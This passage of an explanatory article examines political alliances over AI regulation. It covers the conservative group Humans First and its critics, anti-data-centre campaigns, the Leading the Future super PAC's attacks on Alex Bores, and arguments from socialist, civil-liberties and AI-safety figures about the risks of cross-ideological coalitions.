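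Kremer responded to the charge by saying that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier, that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that she was "not for sale". She acknowledged that the group had not yet repaid the center's loan, but would not disclose its size. More openness about the loan would have given her critics less to speculate about.

Becoming purely conservative didn't satisfy the critics of Humans First, and according to Transformer it may have provoked them further. The group also lost Joe Allen as a result. Allen, a former writer for Bannon's programme, had helped conceive the group and wanted it to stay independent of both parties. He doesn't belong to any movement that expects doom. He thinks the warnings are exaggerated but useful, and objects to AI mainly because he believes transhumanists want to supplant God's creation.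 His role in conceiving Humans First is hard to explain if the group is an effective altruist front.

The group still found support on the right. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Critics in 2023 had described similar proposals as a way for effective altruists to help large companies.

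### Data centres and the midterms

Campaigns against data centres have been the easiest to join, because a person can oppose a noisy building nearby without having an opinion about superintelligence. Chow and Booth, in *The People vs AI*, describe nearly 200 activists in Virginia, both Republicans and Democrats, who gathered to discuss the centres' effects on the environment and society. At a protest in New Jersey that Humans First helped to publicise, most of the demonstrators Transformer interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name. Some progressives had emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, with concerns about the group's conservative ties, but not about effective altruism. Spaziani said she learned of Kremer's role in the 6 January rally only on the day of the protest, and she went ahead with it.

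These campaigns were less vulnerable to the charge of doomerism because they seldom needed to mention catastrophe. They also offered less to people worried about one, since a town can keep out a data centre without making any AI model safer, and the company may build somewhere else.

Candidates for Congress had a harder time avoiding the argument. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, reportedly gave $50 million each. On the other side, rank-and-file employees of AI companies formed the Guardrails Alliance and collected small donations.

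Brockman's donation is good evidence for lumping AI executives with accelerationists. In November he joined Sam Altman in proposing limits on AI's abilities, but his donation had put him on the same side as Marc Andreessen in the fight over regulation. The Guardrails Alliance is evidence against treating the whole industry as one interest, since its members were giving their own money to oppose a fund that their employers' executives and investors supported.

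Leading the Future used the single-movement claim against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who wanted to regulate the largest AI companies. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the fund's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, described him as a tool of effective altruism. Bores had once worked for the surveillance company Palantir, and attack ads partly funded by a Palantir co-founder accused him of having profited from the company's work for immigration enforcement. His opponents therefore portrayed him both as serving a movement that fears AI and as having made money from technology, which gave different groups of voters reasons to distrust him.

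### The case for staying apart

Some critics who don't confuse one group with another still think these alliances are a mistake. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accuses Sanders and the union leaders who spoke in September of making the far right respectable. Kremer had helped organise the rally of 6 January, and one of the Republican speakers had promised mass deportations. A socialist who thinks Trump's movement is more dangerous than AI could agree with everything Bannon says about superintelligence and still refuse to share a stage with him.

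Spitfire News makes a more practical objection. Politicians who want to protect children from chatbots often propose age checks, which can require every adult to upload identification. Nearly everyone at the New York town hall was worried about mass surveillance, yet the organisers praised a Florida bill that might require such checks. If Democrats help pass such laws, Republican officials may be the ones who enforce them, so an ally's wider aims matter even when both sides support the same bill.

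The other main argument is about money. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Musk and in 2021 received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum network. Speakers at the institute's assembly denounced oligarchs, though two very rich men had funded the institute. Nobody has shown that either donor chose the speakers or the demands, and Musk would lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence. But a campaigner who depends on such an organisation may hesitate to criticise it, or may ask for less than she wants.

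Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who fears advanced AI, shares some of this concern. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping AI companies is not why people in AI safety raise the alarm. But he thinks many of them risk becoming "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Outsiders can check this warning by looking at what a group has asked for, which makes it more useful than a general accusation of lumping or capture.

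Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says that money has polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her organisation nevertheless signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as did the Project Liberty Institute, which added a note saying that the parts on liability and competition needed more work.

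That compromise is harder for someone who shares Bender's view of AI. A ban on superintelligence treats it as something companies might build, and she has argued for years that language models are nothing like it. If she signed, she would be publicly supporting a claim she thinks helps companies sell their products. She could still campaign with Yoshua Bengio for watermarks or legal liability, which they could both support without pretending to agree about the future.
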